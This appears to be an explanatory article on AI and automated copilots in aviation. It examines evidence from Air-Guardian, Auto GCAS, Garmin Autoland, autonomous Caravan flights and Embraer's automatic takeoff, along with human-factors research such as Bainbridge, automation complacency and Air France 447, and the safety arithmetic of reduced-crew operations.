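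Six people without training in the task each flew ten rounds with the guardian and ten without it. With the guardian, the collision rate fell from 46% to 23%. The paper gives a p-value of 0.0004, meaning chance alone would rarely produce such a large difference. This probably overstates the certainty, because rounds flown by the same person are not independent. The pilots earned 0.5 points per waypoint plus a tiny amount for staying in the air. Their average score rose from 0.31 to 0.49 with the guardian, which is still fewer than one waypoint per round on average.

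The experiment doesn't show that comparing attention caused the improvement. Yin and colleagues give no collision rate for the network flying alone. If the network crashed less often than these beginners, almost any rule that gave it more time at the controls would have helped. A fairer test would compare Air-Guardian with a version that took over equally often but at random moments.

The team also tested a drone, again with six people, who flew it outdoors towards a red camping chair. Its network learned from about 100 expert demonstrations and from artificial examples of recovering from unfamiliar positions. Here, a network trained to imitate one pilot supplied the human attention map in place of an eye tracker. With the guardian, the average top speed fell from 1.56 to 1.10 and the largest distance from the direct path fell from 1.03 to 0.86, though the improvement in distance was only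 just significant. The paper's results table has no units for these figures.

Yin and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't guarantee safety when the pilot and the network attend to the same thing, because it then leaves the pilot's command unchecked. A pilot can look at a mountain and still pull the nose up until the aircraft stalls, as many of the pilots at Telluride probably did. The system also needs a better way to show who is flying. Mobility Engineering Technology's *AI Co-Pilot Enhances Human Precision for Safer Aviation* mentions feedback suggesting an indicator, such as a bar, to show when the guardian takes control.

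### Pulling up before the ground

Unlike Air-Guardian, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) has an operational record. It protects fighter pilots who are about to fly into the ground, often because they are unconscious, disoriented or concentrating on something else. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) points out that Auto GCAS contains no machine learning.

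The system has to decide when to act. In a simplified pull-up along a circular path, the aircraft loses this much height before it is level:

height lost = V² / a × (1 − cos γ)

V is the speed, a is the upward acceleration and γ is the dive angle. At 650 feet per second in a 30-degree dive, with an acceleration of 129 feet per second squared (about four times gravity), the aircraft loses about 440 feet. It enters the pull-up descending at 325 feet per second, so a system that acts at 1,400 feet has about three seconds to spare, and one that acts at 600 feet has half a second.

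Acting early is safer if the pilot is unconscious, but it would interrupt pilots who dive low on purpose and are about to pull up. Auto GCAS therefore waits until after a pilot would normally have reacted. Air Combat Command, which runs the US Air Force's fighter units, says the system activates only when required to prevent a collision. According to Defence Blog, the pilot can override the system but doesn't have to do anything to start it.

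Flying into the ground was a common cause of death for F-16 pilots. DefenceTalk quotes a count of 34 such accidents and 24 deaths in the US Air Force between 1992 and 2004. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 26% of F-16 losses and 75% of pilot deaths to these accidents. The Air Force began installing the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) in September 2014, and two more F-16 pilots died in such accidents before the end of that year. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the system made its first two saves within four months of being introduced.

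The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Lockheed Martin, one of the system's developers, gives a higher count of 12 aircraft and 13 pilots in *Auto GCAS*. Some of these cases are very convincing. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes one in which a trainee blacked out from the force of a turn or pull-up and could not correct the dive, and the system flew the F-16 away from the ground.

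The laboratory also says that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these fatal accidents. The number of saves isn't enough to confirm this, because calculating a success rate also requires the number of crashes the system failed to prevent. A count of needless pull-ups would be just as useful for judging the system's late activation.

A newer fighter system works more gradually. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports tests on the X-62A, the modified F-16 that also flew the missile-evasion policies. The system blends the pilot's commands with those of a backup controller, using a condition called a control barrier function. In a simple version, the maximum rate of descent is a fixed fraction of the height above a safety floor. With a fraction of 0.1 per second, the aircraft may descend at up to 100 feet per second at 1,000 feet above the floor, but only 10 feet per second at 100 feet above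 it. The system completed all 14 test points, including some in which the pilot deliberately tried to break the limits, but that is too few to establish how it would perform over years of service.

### Garmin's emergency landing

Garmin's Autoland is designed to take over a small aircraft when its pilot can no longer fly. AIN's *NTSB* (2026) describes one such emergency, in which the pilot of a King Air C90A had a cardiac arrest and died in flight, and a passenger had to land the plane. Autoland starts when someone activates it or when the pilot stops interacting with the aircraft. It then chooses an airport, radios air traffic control, lands and tells the passengers how to get out.

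The US regulator certified Autoland in 2020. Walsh (2026), in *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft*, reports that more than 2,500 aircraft of over 15 models now have it. The PC-12 Pro, a single-engine turboprop, joined them in September 2026 after approval in the US and Europe, according to Daleo (2026), in *Emergency Autoland Certified for PC-12 Pro*. Garmin's published descriptions don't indicate that the system learned from recordings of pilots.

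Autoland first completed a landing in a real emergency on 20 December 2025. A Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers suddenly lost cabin pressure over Colorado, and the system activated by itself. SlashGear's *First Emergency 'Autoland'* reports that controllers couldn't reach the pilots. Autoland chose Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver and landed there safely.

The pilots had put on oxygen masks and stayed conscious. They chose to leave the system on and were ready to take over, according to the operator's statement in *За първи път автопилот самостоятелно приземи самолет*, a report by Bulgaria's public broadcaster, БНТ Новини. Dir.bg's *Автопилот за пръв път приземи самолет без човешка намеса* reports that the automatic radio message nevertheless described the crew as incapacitated.

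Autoland detected a real loss of pressure but wrongly treated the pilots as incapacitated. The mistake misinformed people on the ground but did no harm. The landing shows that the system can work outside a test, but one success is very little evidence of how often it would fail. Two capable pilots were also ready to correct the system, which a passenger alone with an unconscious pilot could not do.

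Deciding when to step in is simpler for Auto GCAS and Autoland than for Air-Guardian. Position, speed and terrain largely determine whether a fighter can still avoid the ground, and Autoland can check cabin pressure with a single measurement. No comparable measurement shows whether a pilot has understood what is in front of them.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms if the danger is rare enough. The share of alarms that are real is:

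p × s / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is how often the danger occurs, s is the share of dangers the detector catches, and f is how often it goes off when there is no danger. As an invented example, suppose a pilot becomes incapacitated on one flight in 100,000, and the detector catches 99% of these cases but also goes off on one normal flight in 1,000. A million flights would then produce about ten correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so only about 1% of alarms would be real.

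Catching every case instead of 99% would hardly change the share of alarms that are real. Reducing false alarms to one flight in 100,000 would make about half of them real. A designer can achieve some of this reduction by making the system wait longer before it acts. In most dives that look dangerous at 1,400 feet, the pilot pulls up long before 600 feet, so the few dives that continue that low are much more likely to be real emergencies. Auto GCAS keeps its rate of interference low by waiting, but this reduces its safety margin.

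The Air-Guardian test avoided the problem because its pilots crashed in nearly half their rounds without help, so a takeover had a good chance of replacing a bad decision. Professional crews almost never crash, and they constantly look away from the runway to check their instruments. If a guardian compared its attention with the pilot's once a second and wrongly found a mismatch 0.1% of the time, it would take the controls from a capable pilot 3.6 times an hour on average. The halved collision rate among beginners is therefore weak evidence that the system would make an airliner safer.

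A low share of real alarms can still be acceptable if the false ones do little harm. Acting on an alarm is worthwhile when:

q × B > (1 − q) × C

Here q is the chance that the alarm is real, B is the harm that acting prevents in a real emergency, and C is the harm that acting causes in a false alarm. At q = 1%, B has to be more than 99 times C. An unnecessary emergency landing with alert pilots aboard usually means a diversion and some embarrassment, while a crash that Autoland fails to prevent would kill everyone aboard, so Autoland could pass this test even with 99 false activations for each real one. A system that wrongly takes the controls just above the runway could itself cause a crash. B and C would then be about equal, so more than half of its alarms would have to be real.

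A false alarm from an advising system mainly wastes the pilot's attention, and the harm grows with repetition. A pilot who has dismissed 99 false warnings may well dismiss the next one. At Telluride, nine of the eleven pilots with the language model had given up on it by the second flight, many of them annoyed by its long answers. Because they distrusted it, they avoided its wrong advice about the flaps, but they would also have missed any good advice.

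## Copilots that fly while the pilot supervises

A pilot can ignore a system that only advises, but has to keep checking one that flies the aircraft. Several companies have flown such systems, and Brazil has approved one for an airliner. The companies say a lot about how much their systems did but very little about how well a person could have taken over.

### Three Cessna Caravans

In Merlin's May 2026 demonstration flight, the software steered and answered the radio, and the test pilot approved the course changes. CNN reports that the company has made hundreds of test flights but doesn't say how often a pilot had to take over. Merlin's technology chief, Tim Burns, describes the approach as "co-pilot first, not an empty cockpit" in Runway Girl Network's *Merlin Labs sees incremental path to pilot free passenger flights* (2026). He has in mind cargo, firefighting and medical flights in small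 turboprops, where the system would help a pilot who usually works alone. But Merlin also offers a version for large cargo aircraft that would let one pilot do the work of two.

Merlin is seeking approval in New Zealand first, with the FAA coordinating. Merlin (2026) announced in August that it had passed the third stage of the regulator's software review, which confirms that the company has tested its flight control computer and radio system against their requirements. Software that meets every requirement can still mishandle a situation the requirements don't cover. Merlin and the regulator also agreed on what evidence would show that the machine-learned speech function is safe, but Merlin still has to produce it.

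Later that month, Merlin (2026) announced that its own engineers could now approve certain design changes. This authority reflects the regulator's confidence in the company's engineering organization but doesn't certify the copilot. According to CAPA's *Merlin announces USD80m PIPE investment*, the company makes its certification test flights in New Zealand under an experimental certificate.

Merlin's documented use of learning concerns speech. Popular Science's *The Air Force plans to test an AI copilot* describes training on the voices of air traffic controllers from around the world. In an essay on certification, Merlin writes that each autonomous flight produces data on how the aircraft actually behaves. Engineers could use this data to improve a controller, but it comes from the system's own flying rather than from a pilot's. Neither account describes a policy trained on pilots' control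 movements.

Joby Aviation, a maker of electric air taxis, flew its own modified Caravan in stages from Concord, California, to the Outer Banks of North Carolina between 7 and 14 September 2026. Ryan (2026), in *Joby Flies Autonomous Caravan Coast-to-Coast*, reports that the aircraft covered 3,199 miles and that the safety pilot aboard made no control inputs. The autonomous system taxied, took off and landed by itself at each stop. The aircraft flew under an experimental certificate that required the safety pilot, according to Szondy (2026), in *Historic first US coast-to-coast autonomous flight completed*.

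A second pilot supervised from the ground, at times from 2,323 miles away. Joby Aviation's *Joby Autonomous Aircraft Begins Cross-Country Tour* (2026) explains that this remote pilot is the pilot in command, updates the flight plan and talks to air traffic control. The count of zero control inputs excludes all of that work. *Autonomous airplane completes first cross-country flight* (Paul, 2026) reports that the aircraft rerouted around thunderstorms, but it isn't clear whether the software or the remote pilot chose the detours. If the remote pilot chose them, the crossing is good evidence that the software can steer the aircraft but weak evidence that it can judge the weather.

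An earlier test gives a rough idea of what a record without interventions is worth. During a military exercise around Hawaii in 2025, the same system flew for more than 40 hours, and the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Autonomous aircraft capabilities showcased by AFWERX, Joby at Department-Level Exercise* reports that the safety pilot never had to take over. If the need to take over arises at a steady rate of r times an hour, the chance of 40 hours without one is:

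e^(−40r)

This chance falls to 5% when r is 0.075, so the record is compatible with pilots needing to intervene as often as once every 13 hours. Joby's total of more than 400 flights and 800 automated hours could support a much stronger claim, but the company hasn't said how many times a pilot took over.

Joby acquired the system from a start-up called Xwing in 2024. Xwing used machine learning to recognize runways and other aircraft in camera images, according to Aerospace Testing International, and The Air Current's *Xwing is wading into the shallow end of deep learning AI* describes AI's role in the first version as limited. The documented use of machine learning is therefore for interpreting images, and nothing published shows that the system learned to move the controls by copying pilots. Xwing filed a certification plan for uncrewed cargo flights with the FAA in 2023, according to Axios'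 *One startup is a big step closer to pilotless commercial cargo flights* (2023), but this only started the certification process.

In November 2023, Reliable Robotics, another Californian company, flew a Caravan with nobody aboard, whereas all of Joby's flights had carried a safety pilot. The flight lasted only about 12 minutes, and a remote pilot supervised it from about 50 miles away. The company says its autopilot stays engaged from taxiing to braking after landing. The FAA had accepted the company's certification plan earlier that year, and the company said the plan needed no exemptions from existing rules. Its description of the system focuses on navigation and backup equipment and doesn't mention copying pilots.

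### An airliner that raises its own nose

Embraer's automatic takeoff system is for a much larger aircraft and controls a much smaller part of the flight. Embraer announced on 30 November 2026 that Brazil's civil aviation agency, ANAC, had certified the system for the E195-E2 airliner. In *Planes already fly themselves. Computers can help them take off now too*, DeGeurin (2026) explains that a pilot still sets the thrust and keeps the aircraft straight on the runway. The software controls pitch and bank from rotation, when the nose comes up, through the initial climb.

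Pilots raise the nose at slightly different speeds and rates, and the software does it more consistently. A more precise takeoff needs less runway, so the aircraft can carry more fuel or payload from a short runway. Embraer has estimated an extra 350 nautical miles of range from London City Airport, according to AVweb's *Embraer Automatic Takeoff System Nears Certification*. The Rio Times' *Embraer Wins Approval for Automatic Takeoff* (2026) notes that Embraer's announcement of the approval gave no figure for the benefit and no date for the system to enter service.

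The FAA's existing rules don't cover such a system because they were written on the assumption that a person raises the nose, so in October 2026 the agency proposed special conditions. The main limits, according to AVweb's *FAA Sets Rules for Embraer’s Automatic Takeoff System*, are that variations in the system may lengthen the takeoff by no more than 1% with both engines running, and not at all after an engine failure. Meeting the conditions would be a step towards US approval, which Embraer did not yet have when Brazil certified the system.

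In FlightGlobal's *Embraer underlines safety aspects of automatic rotation and take-off system*, Embraer's engineering chief says the company developed a new control law and refined it through thousands of simulated takeoffs. He calls the system automatic, "not an autonomous system", and compares it to autoland. Embraer doesn't claim that the system learned from pilots.

The system still changes what pilots must be ready for. A single failure disengages it, and the pilot must take over, possibly with the nose halfway up. It also disengages if a pilot pulls back at the "rotate" call, as every airline pilot has practised. Pilots must therefore avoid this familiar movement on normal takeoffs but make it immediately if a failure disengages the system. Embraer says such failures are extremely improbable, and it plans a half-day class for pilots. ANAC observed how pilots responded during crosswind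 tests, but the public accounts don't include response times.

### Ten seconds on final approach

When the automation goes wrong, a supervising pilot has to notice the fault, understand it, take control and recover. Near the ground, the longer each step takes, the less height the pilot has left for the recovery.

Suppose an airliner is on final approach at 140 knots. On a 3-degree path it descends at about 12 feet per second, and a fault suddenly makes the system push the nose down until the aircraft is sinking at 25 feet per second. The pilot takes three seconds to notice, three to understand and one to take control. The height the aircraft needs is:

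H = v × t + v² / 2a

Here v is the rate of descent, t is the time before the pilot acts, and a is the upward acceleration during the recovery, set at 6.4 feet per second squared (a fifth of gravity). All the times are invented, and the calculation leaves out the delay before the aircraft responds.

| Step | Time (s) | Height lost (ft) |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 3 | 75 |
| Understand | 3 | 75 |
| Take control | 1 | 25 |
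| Recover | 3.9 | 49 |
| Total | 10.9 | 224 |

The aircraft levels out 76 feet above the ground if the fault occurs at 300 feet, but hits the ground before the pilot can stop the descent if it occurs at 200 feet. A pilot who is already following the approach closely, with a hand on the controls, might get through the first three steps in 2.5 seconds. The aircraft would then lose about 111 feet in total, making the fault at 200 feet survivable. With a remote pilot, the radio link would add a delay, and the aircraft would descend another 25 feet for every second of it.

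A gentle fault can leave the pilot less height to recover than a violent one, because it takes longer to notice. Suppose the fault begins at 500 feet and adds only 2 feet per second to the normal descent. If nothing forces the pilot to look, and they notice only when the aircraft is 50 feet below its path, 25 seconds have passed and the aircraft is at about 140 feet. The pilot then needs another four seconds to understand the fault and take control, and the aircraft descends to roughly 66 feet before it recovers.

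### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial plant operators, explained why supervising a machine is hard to do well. The paper starts from the designer's view that people are unreliable and should be replaced by machines. The designer automates whatever can be automated, which leaves the operator with an odd collection of tasks that the designer couldn't work out how to automate, plus the duty to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

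Taking over requires more skill than ordinary operation, because something is already wrong. But an operator who rarely controls the process by hand gets worse at it. Bainbridge argues that thinking skills also decline without practice, because people recall knowledge more easily when they use it often, and they learn a process by acting on it and seeing the result. She adds that an operator needs to know what the process is currently doing. The plant operators she describes would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to find this out, but a pilot who has to take over at 200 feet doesn't have that time.

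Watching is no easier. Bainbridge cites research from the 1940s and 1950s showing that people could not pay attention effectively for more than about half an hour when little was happening. An alarm could alert the pilot, but somebody would still have to notice if the alarm failed. A good automatic controller can also hide a fault by correcting for it until the controller runs out of control authority. The crew described earlier, who found their airliner in a steep bank at 31,000 feet, discovered the problem late for much the same reason.

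Her last irony is that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice. She also warned that the first generation of supervisors relies on skills learned under manual control. An experienced test pilot supervising Merlin's system has thousands of hours of hand flying to draw on, but a pilot who trained alongside it from the beginning might not.

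Even if Bainbridge is right, automation can still make flying safer. A system that prevents a thousand ordinary mistakes can be worth having even if people handle its rare failures badly. But Bainbridge shows that designers can't assume the human backup will be fully effective when they weigh those benefits and risks. Only experiments can measure how much less effective the backup becomes.

### How well people watch, react and fly by hand

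*Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) measured how well people monitor an automatic system. Volunteers flew a simple flight simulation on a personal computer in four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system looked for engine faults, and they had to catch any fault it missed. The system caught a constant share of the faults for some volunteers, either 87.5% or 56.25%, and switched between those two rates every ten minutes for others.

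After about 20 minutes, people with the constant system caught substantially fewer of the faults their system missed than people whose system kept changing. When they had only the engine to watch, people caught faults very well with either system. So the volunteers could monitor the engine, but monitoring was the first task they gave up when they had other work to do. This is a concern for a copilot meant to free the pilot for other work.

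The experiment probably understates the problem in one respect, because even its better system missed one fault in eight. An airliner's autopilot may go years without a serious failure, so its pilot has far less reason to check it. On the other hand, professional pilots have training and a colleague, which the volunteers lacked.

Takeover times vary a great deal from person to person. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) put 26 drivers in a car simulator and asked them to take back control from an automated car in non-urgent situations. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, and took longer if they were reading. These were drivers rather than pilots, and urgency would have sped up the slower ones, but the range is still a reason to be wary of any safety case that uses an average takeover time. In the approach example above, a pilot who takes seven seconds to act needs 224 feet, and one who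 takes 12 seconds needs about 349.

Pilots in a simulator usually know that an emergency is coming, so they perform better than they would if it surprised them. In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) tested 18 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator on a stall, a wind shear near the ground and an engine failure on takeoff. The pilots responded well when the events came in the form familiar from training, but their responses were slower and much more varied when the same events came unexpectedly. Landman and colleagues (2017) found something similar with 20 airline pilots, who had more trouble following the stall recovery steps they had just practised when the stall took them by surprise.

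The evidence on hand flying differs by skill. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' aircraft control and instrument scanning had mostly held up, even among those who said they rarely practised. The pilots had more trouble with mental tasks that automation normally handles, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognizing that an instrument had failed. Those whose minds wandered more when the automation was on tended to do worse on these tasks.

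Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) examined handling more closely in *Flying the Needles*, where 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew an approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make few landings, flew less precisely than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted precision better than total experience did. Its size and random selection make this the stronger of the two studies on handling, but it compares pilots who already had different jobs, so it can't completely separate the effect of practice from other differences between them.

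The two studies are reasonably consistent. Pilots who rarely fly by hand become less precise, but most can still control the aircraft. Their ability to work out what has gone wrong seems more fragile, and a supervised copilot would leave that task to them.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris was crossing the Atlantic at 35,000 feet. The captain had gone to rest and left two first officers at the controls. The French accident investigation bureau, the BEA, reconstructed the next few minutes in its 2012 final report.

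Ice crystals blocked the pitot probes, which measure the pressure of the oncoming air to determine airspeed. The speed readings became inconsistent, and the autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected. The flight controls switched to a mode that no longer prevented a stall. The pilot flying announced that he had the controls and pulled the nose up.

The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet and lost speed. Forty-six seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the stall warning began to sound and continued without a break for 54 seconds. Neither pilot mentioned it. They never carried out the procedure for unreliable airspeed, which gives pitch and thrust settings for flying safely without a speed reading. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the disconnection, when the aircraft was already falling, and did not identify the stall either. The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and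 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people aboard.

Ice blocked the probes for only about a minute. After that, the fall itself disturbed the readings because the air was meeting the probes at such a steep angle. When the measured speed dropped below 60 knots, the computers treated the angle measurement as invalid and the stall warning stopped. If the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the speed reading recovered and the warning came back. The flight director's guidance also reappeared on the displays several times, at times directing the pilot to raise the nose.

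The crew completed two of the four steps in the approach example immediately. An alarm alerted them that the autopilot had disconnected, and they took control within seconds. They had several minutes and plenty of height for the other two steps, but they never understood that the aircraft had stalled, so they never began the recovery. The BEA found that neither first officer had trained in flying by hand or handling unreliable airspeed at high altitude. The accident is close to what Bainbridge predicted, including an operator who takes over without knowing the machine's current state.

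The accident is weaker evidence about AI copilots. The A330's conventional autopilot correctly detected the inconsistent readings. A learned policy that took airspeed as an input might have kept flying on the false values without alerting the crew. The BEA also examined other flights in which Airbus aircraft lost their speed readings in the same way, and those crews kept control. A handover to surprised pilots therefore usually works, and one accident can't show how often it fails. But this one shows that a handover can fail even with two qualified pilots in their seats, a working aircraft and seven miles of altitude, so a designer who relies on one pilot in worse conditions should have evidence that the handover will work.

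### Keeping the pilot ready or keeping the autopilot on

One response is to make the fault easier to understand. The BEA recommended that regulators consider requiring a display of the angle at which the wing meets the air, which would have shown the Air France crew directly that the wing had stalled. It also asked for a review of how the stall warning worked. Both would probably have helped, since the crew didn't understand what was happening. But they had already missed a warning that sounded for nearly a minute, and they might have missed the display too.

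The second response is practice, and what pilots practise matters. Landman and colleagues (2018) trained two groups of ten pilots to handle controllability problems in a simulator. One group got the problems in a predictable order, while the other's training was unpredictable and varied. In a surprise test afterwards, the second group was better at applying what it had learned. The study was small, but its finding agrees with the earlier result that pilots do well mainly on the emergencies they expect. The study by Casner, Geven and colleagues suggests that pilots should practise diagnosing problems as well as handling them. Pilots can't rehearse faults that nobody has thought of, which Bainbridge had already identified as the limit of simulator training.

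A third response is to share the work so that the pilot stays involved. In a 1996 experiment with the same kind of flight simulation as before, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy gave the automated engine-watching task back to some volunteers for ten minutes in the middle of the session. When the automation resumed, those volunteers caught significantly more of its failures than those who had never had the task back. The measure is useful and easy to apply, but the experiment was too short to show how long the benefit lasts.

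Merlin's "Authorize" command also keeps the pilot involved, because the aircraft doesn't turn until the pilot agrees. This works if the pilot checks each turn before approving it, but after the system has been right several hundred times, the pilot may approve turns out of habit. Merlin could test this by having the system propose an occasional wrong turn in a simulator and counting how many the pilots approve.

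The last response is to keep the automation engaged when its readings fail. Mykel Kochenderfer of Stanford University argued for this after the 2018 Lion Air crash, telling Aerospace America that a system should not fail in an unusual way and then transfer control to a human who won't know how to recover. His group's method works out good decisions in advance for a very large number of situations, including ones in which a sensor is wrong. In flight, the software estimates how far to trust each reading. If the airspeed reading drops from 200 knots to zero in one second, it treats the zero as improbable and gives it little weight.

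This approach suits the Air France case well. An aircraft in steady cruise will generally stay in steady flight for a minute if something holds its pitch and thrust constant. The ice blocked the probes for about that long. The system would have needed neither a correct airspeed reading nor machine learning. Boeing's 787 can already replace a lost airspeed reading with one calculated from the wing's angle to the air.

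The Lion Air crash shows the danger of automation that stays engaged when its readings are false. According to preliminary findings described in Aerospace America, an automatic system received false readings of the wing's angle and pushed the nose down some 20 times. The crew fought it but didn't manage to turn it off, and 189 people died. On Air France 447, by contrast, the automation stopped acting when its readings failed. Automation can safely stay engaged only if it detects the false reading and can act safely without it.

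Kochenderfer is confident that software will eventually handle such cases better than people, because it can weigh many unlikely explanations at once. He also says somebody has to validate its reasoning, and his method makes this easier by setting the decisions before the flight. The designers still have to include the right possibilities, because a fault they left out would surprise the pilot, just as the ice did.

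The choice of default matters more near the ground. In cruise, a copilot that holds a safe pitch and thrust gives the crew minutes to work out what has happened. At 200 feet with a false height reading, an aircraft that holds its present path hits the ground in about 16 seconds. The safe default is then a go-around, and the copilot has to start it without waiting for the pilot to understand why.

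## Whether an AI copilot should assist two pilots or replace one

An AI copilot that can start a go-around by itself would help a crew of two, and it might also let an airline fly with one pilot. An airline could keep two pilots as now, add an AI copilot to the crew, or replace one of the pilots with it.

Adding the software and removing a pilot are separate changes. If a study compares today's two-pilot crews with one pilot and an AI copilot, the benefit of the software can hide the harm of removing a pilot. As a hypothetical example, suppose two-pilot crews have 10 serious incidents per million flights, adding an AI copilot would cut this to 4, and then removing one pilot would raise it back to 10. A manufacturer could truthfully say that one pilot with the software is as safe as two pilots today, but passengers would be safer if the airline bought the software and kept both pilots.

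In a reduced-crew operation, one pilot is at the controls for part or all of an airline flight that now needs two. EASA requires any such operation to be at least as safe as today's two-pilot flying. That is a sensible minimum, but it doesn't account for how much safer two pilots could be with the software.

### Where the 80% figure comes from

*Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, a 2019 NASA report by Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues, says accident data suggest that human error is "implicated in up to 80%" of accidents. People who want fewer pilots often make the stronger claim that human error causes 80% of accidents. The report notes that people have used the figure to justify plans for aviation with a much smaller human role. Uber, for instance, cited pilot error as a leading cause of deaths when it argued that air taxis should become fully autonomous as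 quickly as possible.

Holbrook and Null's *The Unintended Consequences of Focusing on Human Error* cites two sources for the figure, a 2003 book on accident analysis by Wiegmann and Shappell and a 2000 magazine article about the US Navy's efforts to reduce mishaps caused by crews. Naval flying includes landing on ships and training for combat, so its accidents are a poor guide to airline accidents. A figure from Kramer, Etherington and colleagues is narrower and more relevant. They report that the flight crew was a causal factor in over 60% of fatal accidents involving large transport aircraft.

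"Implicated" also covers much more than "caused". If an engine fails and the crew then shuts down the wrong one, human error is implicated, but so is the engine failure. "Human" can include mechanics and air traffic controllers, and removing the pilots would not prevent their mistakes.

The percentage of accidents involving human error can rise even when pilots haven't got worse. Suppose 40 accidents a year involve human error and another 40 come from machine failures alone. If better engineering reduces the accidents from machine failures alone to 10, the share involving human error rises from 50% to 80%.

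### The accidents that didn't happen

The biggest problem with the 80% figure is that it counts only accidents, so it usually leaves out cases where a pilot prevents one, such as by noticing a failing pump and landing safely.

A working group of regulators and industry completed the FAA's *OUFPMS Report* in 2013, using records from trained observers on 9,155 normal flights around the world. Only one flight in ten followed the plan the crew had originally entered in the navigation computer, and almost 60% encountered bad weather of some kind. The working group concluded that pilots frequently reduce risk and that the aviation system is designed to rely on this. It also found weaknesses in how pilots fly by hand, manage malfunctions and use automation.

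According to Holbrook and colleagues, the same report found that crews must deal with a malfunction on 20% of flights. Holbrook later combined this with the 80% figure in what he calls a thought experiment. Over ten years, jets worldwide made about 244 million departures and had 388 accidents. If human error played a part in 80% of those accidents, it contributed to about 310. If pilots managed a malfunction on 20% of the other flights, they did so about 48.8 million times, or roughly 157,000 times for every accident involving human error.

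The main US pilots' union, the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), printed this ratio in its magazine. ALPA's *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024) describes it as the number of times pilots intervened to keep flights safe for every time human error contributed to an accident. This is an overstatement, because many malfunctions are minor and would not have led to a crash if the crew had ignored them.

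Pilots prevent more accidents than they contribute to if more than one in 157,000 of the malfunctions they manage would otherwise have ended in an accident. That seems very likely, since even one in 10,000 would mean about 4,900 accidents prevented in ten years. But Kramer writes that little or no quantitative data exist on how many accidents crews prevent.

None of this shows what the second pilot contributes, because the ratio compares having pilots with having none. NASA and the FAA studied that contribution in a Boeing 737-800 simulator. They assigned pilots to fly as a normal crew of two, as a reduced crew or alone, and gave them six kinds of problem, including a hydraulic leak. Werfelman (2018) quotes the researchers' conclusion that human adaptability was instrumental in recovering safely, even when a pilot flew alone. This result supports keeping a person in the cockpit, but it also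 shows that one person can sometimes be enough.

### How much a second check is worth

One pilot catches some of the other's mistakes, and an AI copilot could do the same. The value of having both a second pilot and an AI copilot depends on whether they miss the same mistakes.

Suppose the second pilot and the AI copilot each miss 1 in 100 of the errors made by the pilot flying. If their misses are independent, the probability that both miss a given error is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000.

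Now suppose 10% of each checker's misses come from a cause that affects both, such as a false altitude reading. The chance that both miss an error is:

P = s × p + ((1 − s) × p)²

Here p is each checker's chance of missing an error and s is the share of misses with a common cause. With p = 0.01 and s = 0.1, the chance that both miss an error is 0.001 + 0.009² = 0.001081, or about 1 in 925. The common cause accounts for over 90% of that. Even if the checkers never missed anything for separate reasons, they would still both miss 1 error in 1,000.

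The table shows how many of 10,000 errors by the pilot flying would get past everyone else.

| Arrangement | Independent misses | 10% of misses share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Two pilots | 100 | 100 |
| Two pilots with AI | 1 | 11 |
| One pilot with AI | 100 | 100 |

In this example the software catches errors as well as the second pilot does, so it could take over that task without loss. But by replacing the pilot, the airline would give up the ninefold improvement from using both, or a hundredfold one if their misses were independent. The second pilot also talks on the radio, helps diagnose failures and takes over if the other pilot collapses, and the software would have to match that work too.

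Two pilots don't fail independently. On Air France 447, both first officers had the same false speed readings and the same gap in their training, and both missed the stall. Software that uses other sensors might share fewer of a pilot's mistakes than a second pilot with the same training does. This is a good reason to add it to a crew of two.

### Whether a copied pilot makes the same mistakes

A policy trained on pilots' recordings may be less useful as a check on the pilot, because it won't flag a mistake it has learned to make itself. Suppose it would make the same mistake as the pilot in 10% of cases and misses 1% of the rest. It then misses 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 10.9% of the pilot's mistakes, or 1,090 out of 10,000. If it shared none of the pilot's mistakes and missed 1% of them, it would miss 100.

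Behavioural cloning probably copies some kinds of mistakes more than others. Training tends to smooth out random slips, as in the 1992 study, but a habit that pilots share appears throughout the data, so the system learns it as correct. For example, the earlier Intelligent Autopilot System picked up Baomar's bad habits with the throttle and flaps. The language model at Telluride learned from text rather than recorded flying, but its flap advice also failed as a check because it matched what many pilots already believed.

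These cases show that software can share people's mistakes, but none of the imitation studies described earlier measured how often a copied policy and a pilot go wrong in the same situation. Researchers could measure this without much difficulty by putting pilots and the policy through the same 1,000 simulated approaches. If the pilots made a serious error on 50 and the policy on 40, they would both err on about two by chance (1,000 × 0.05 × 0.04). If they both erred on 20, the policy would be a much weaker check than its own error rate suggests. Some of that overlap would come from approaches that are hard for anyone, but it would weaken the check just as much.

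### Europe's study of one pilot in the cruise

EASA commissioned the most thorough examination of reduced crews from a group led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) present the results in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, and the opinions in it are theirs rather than EASA's.

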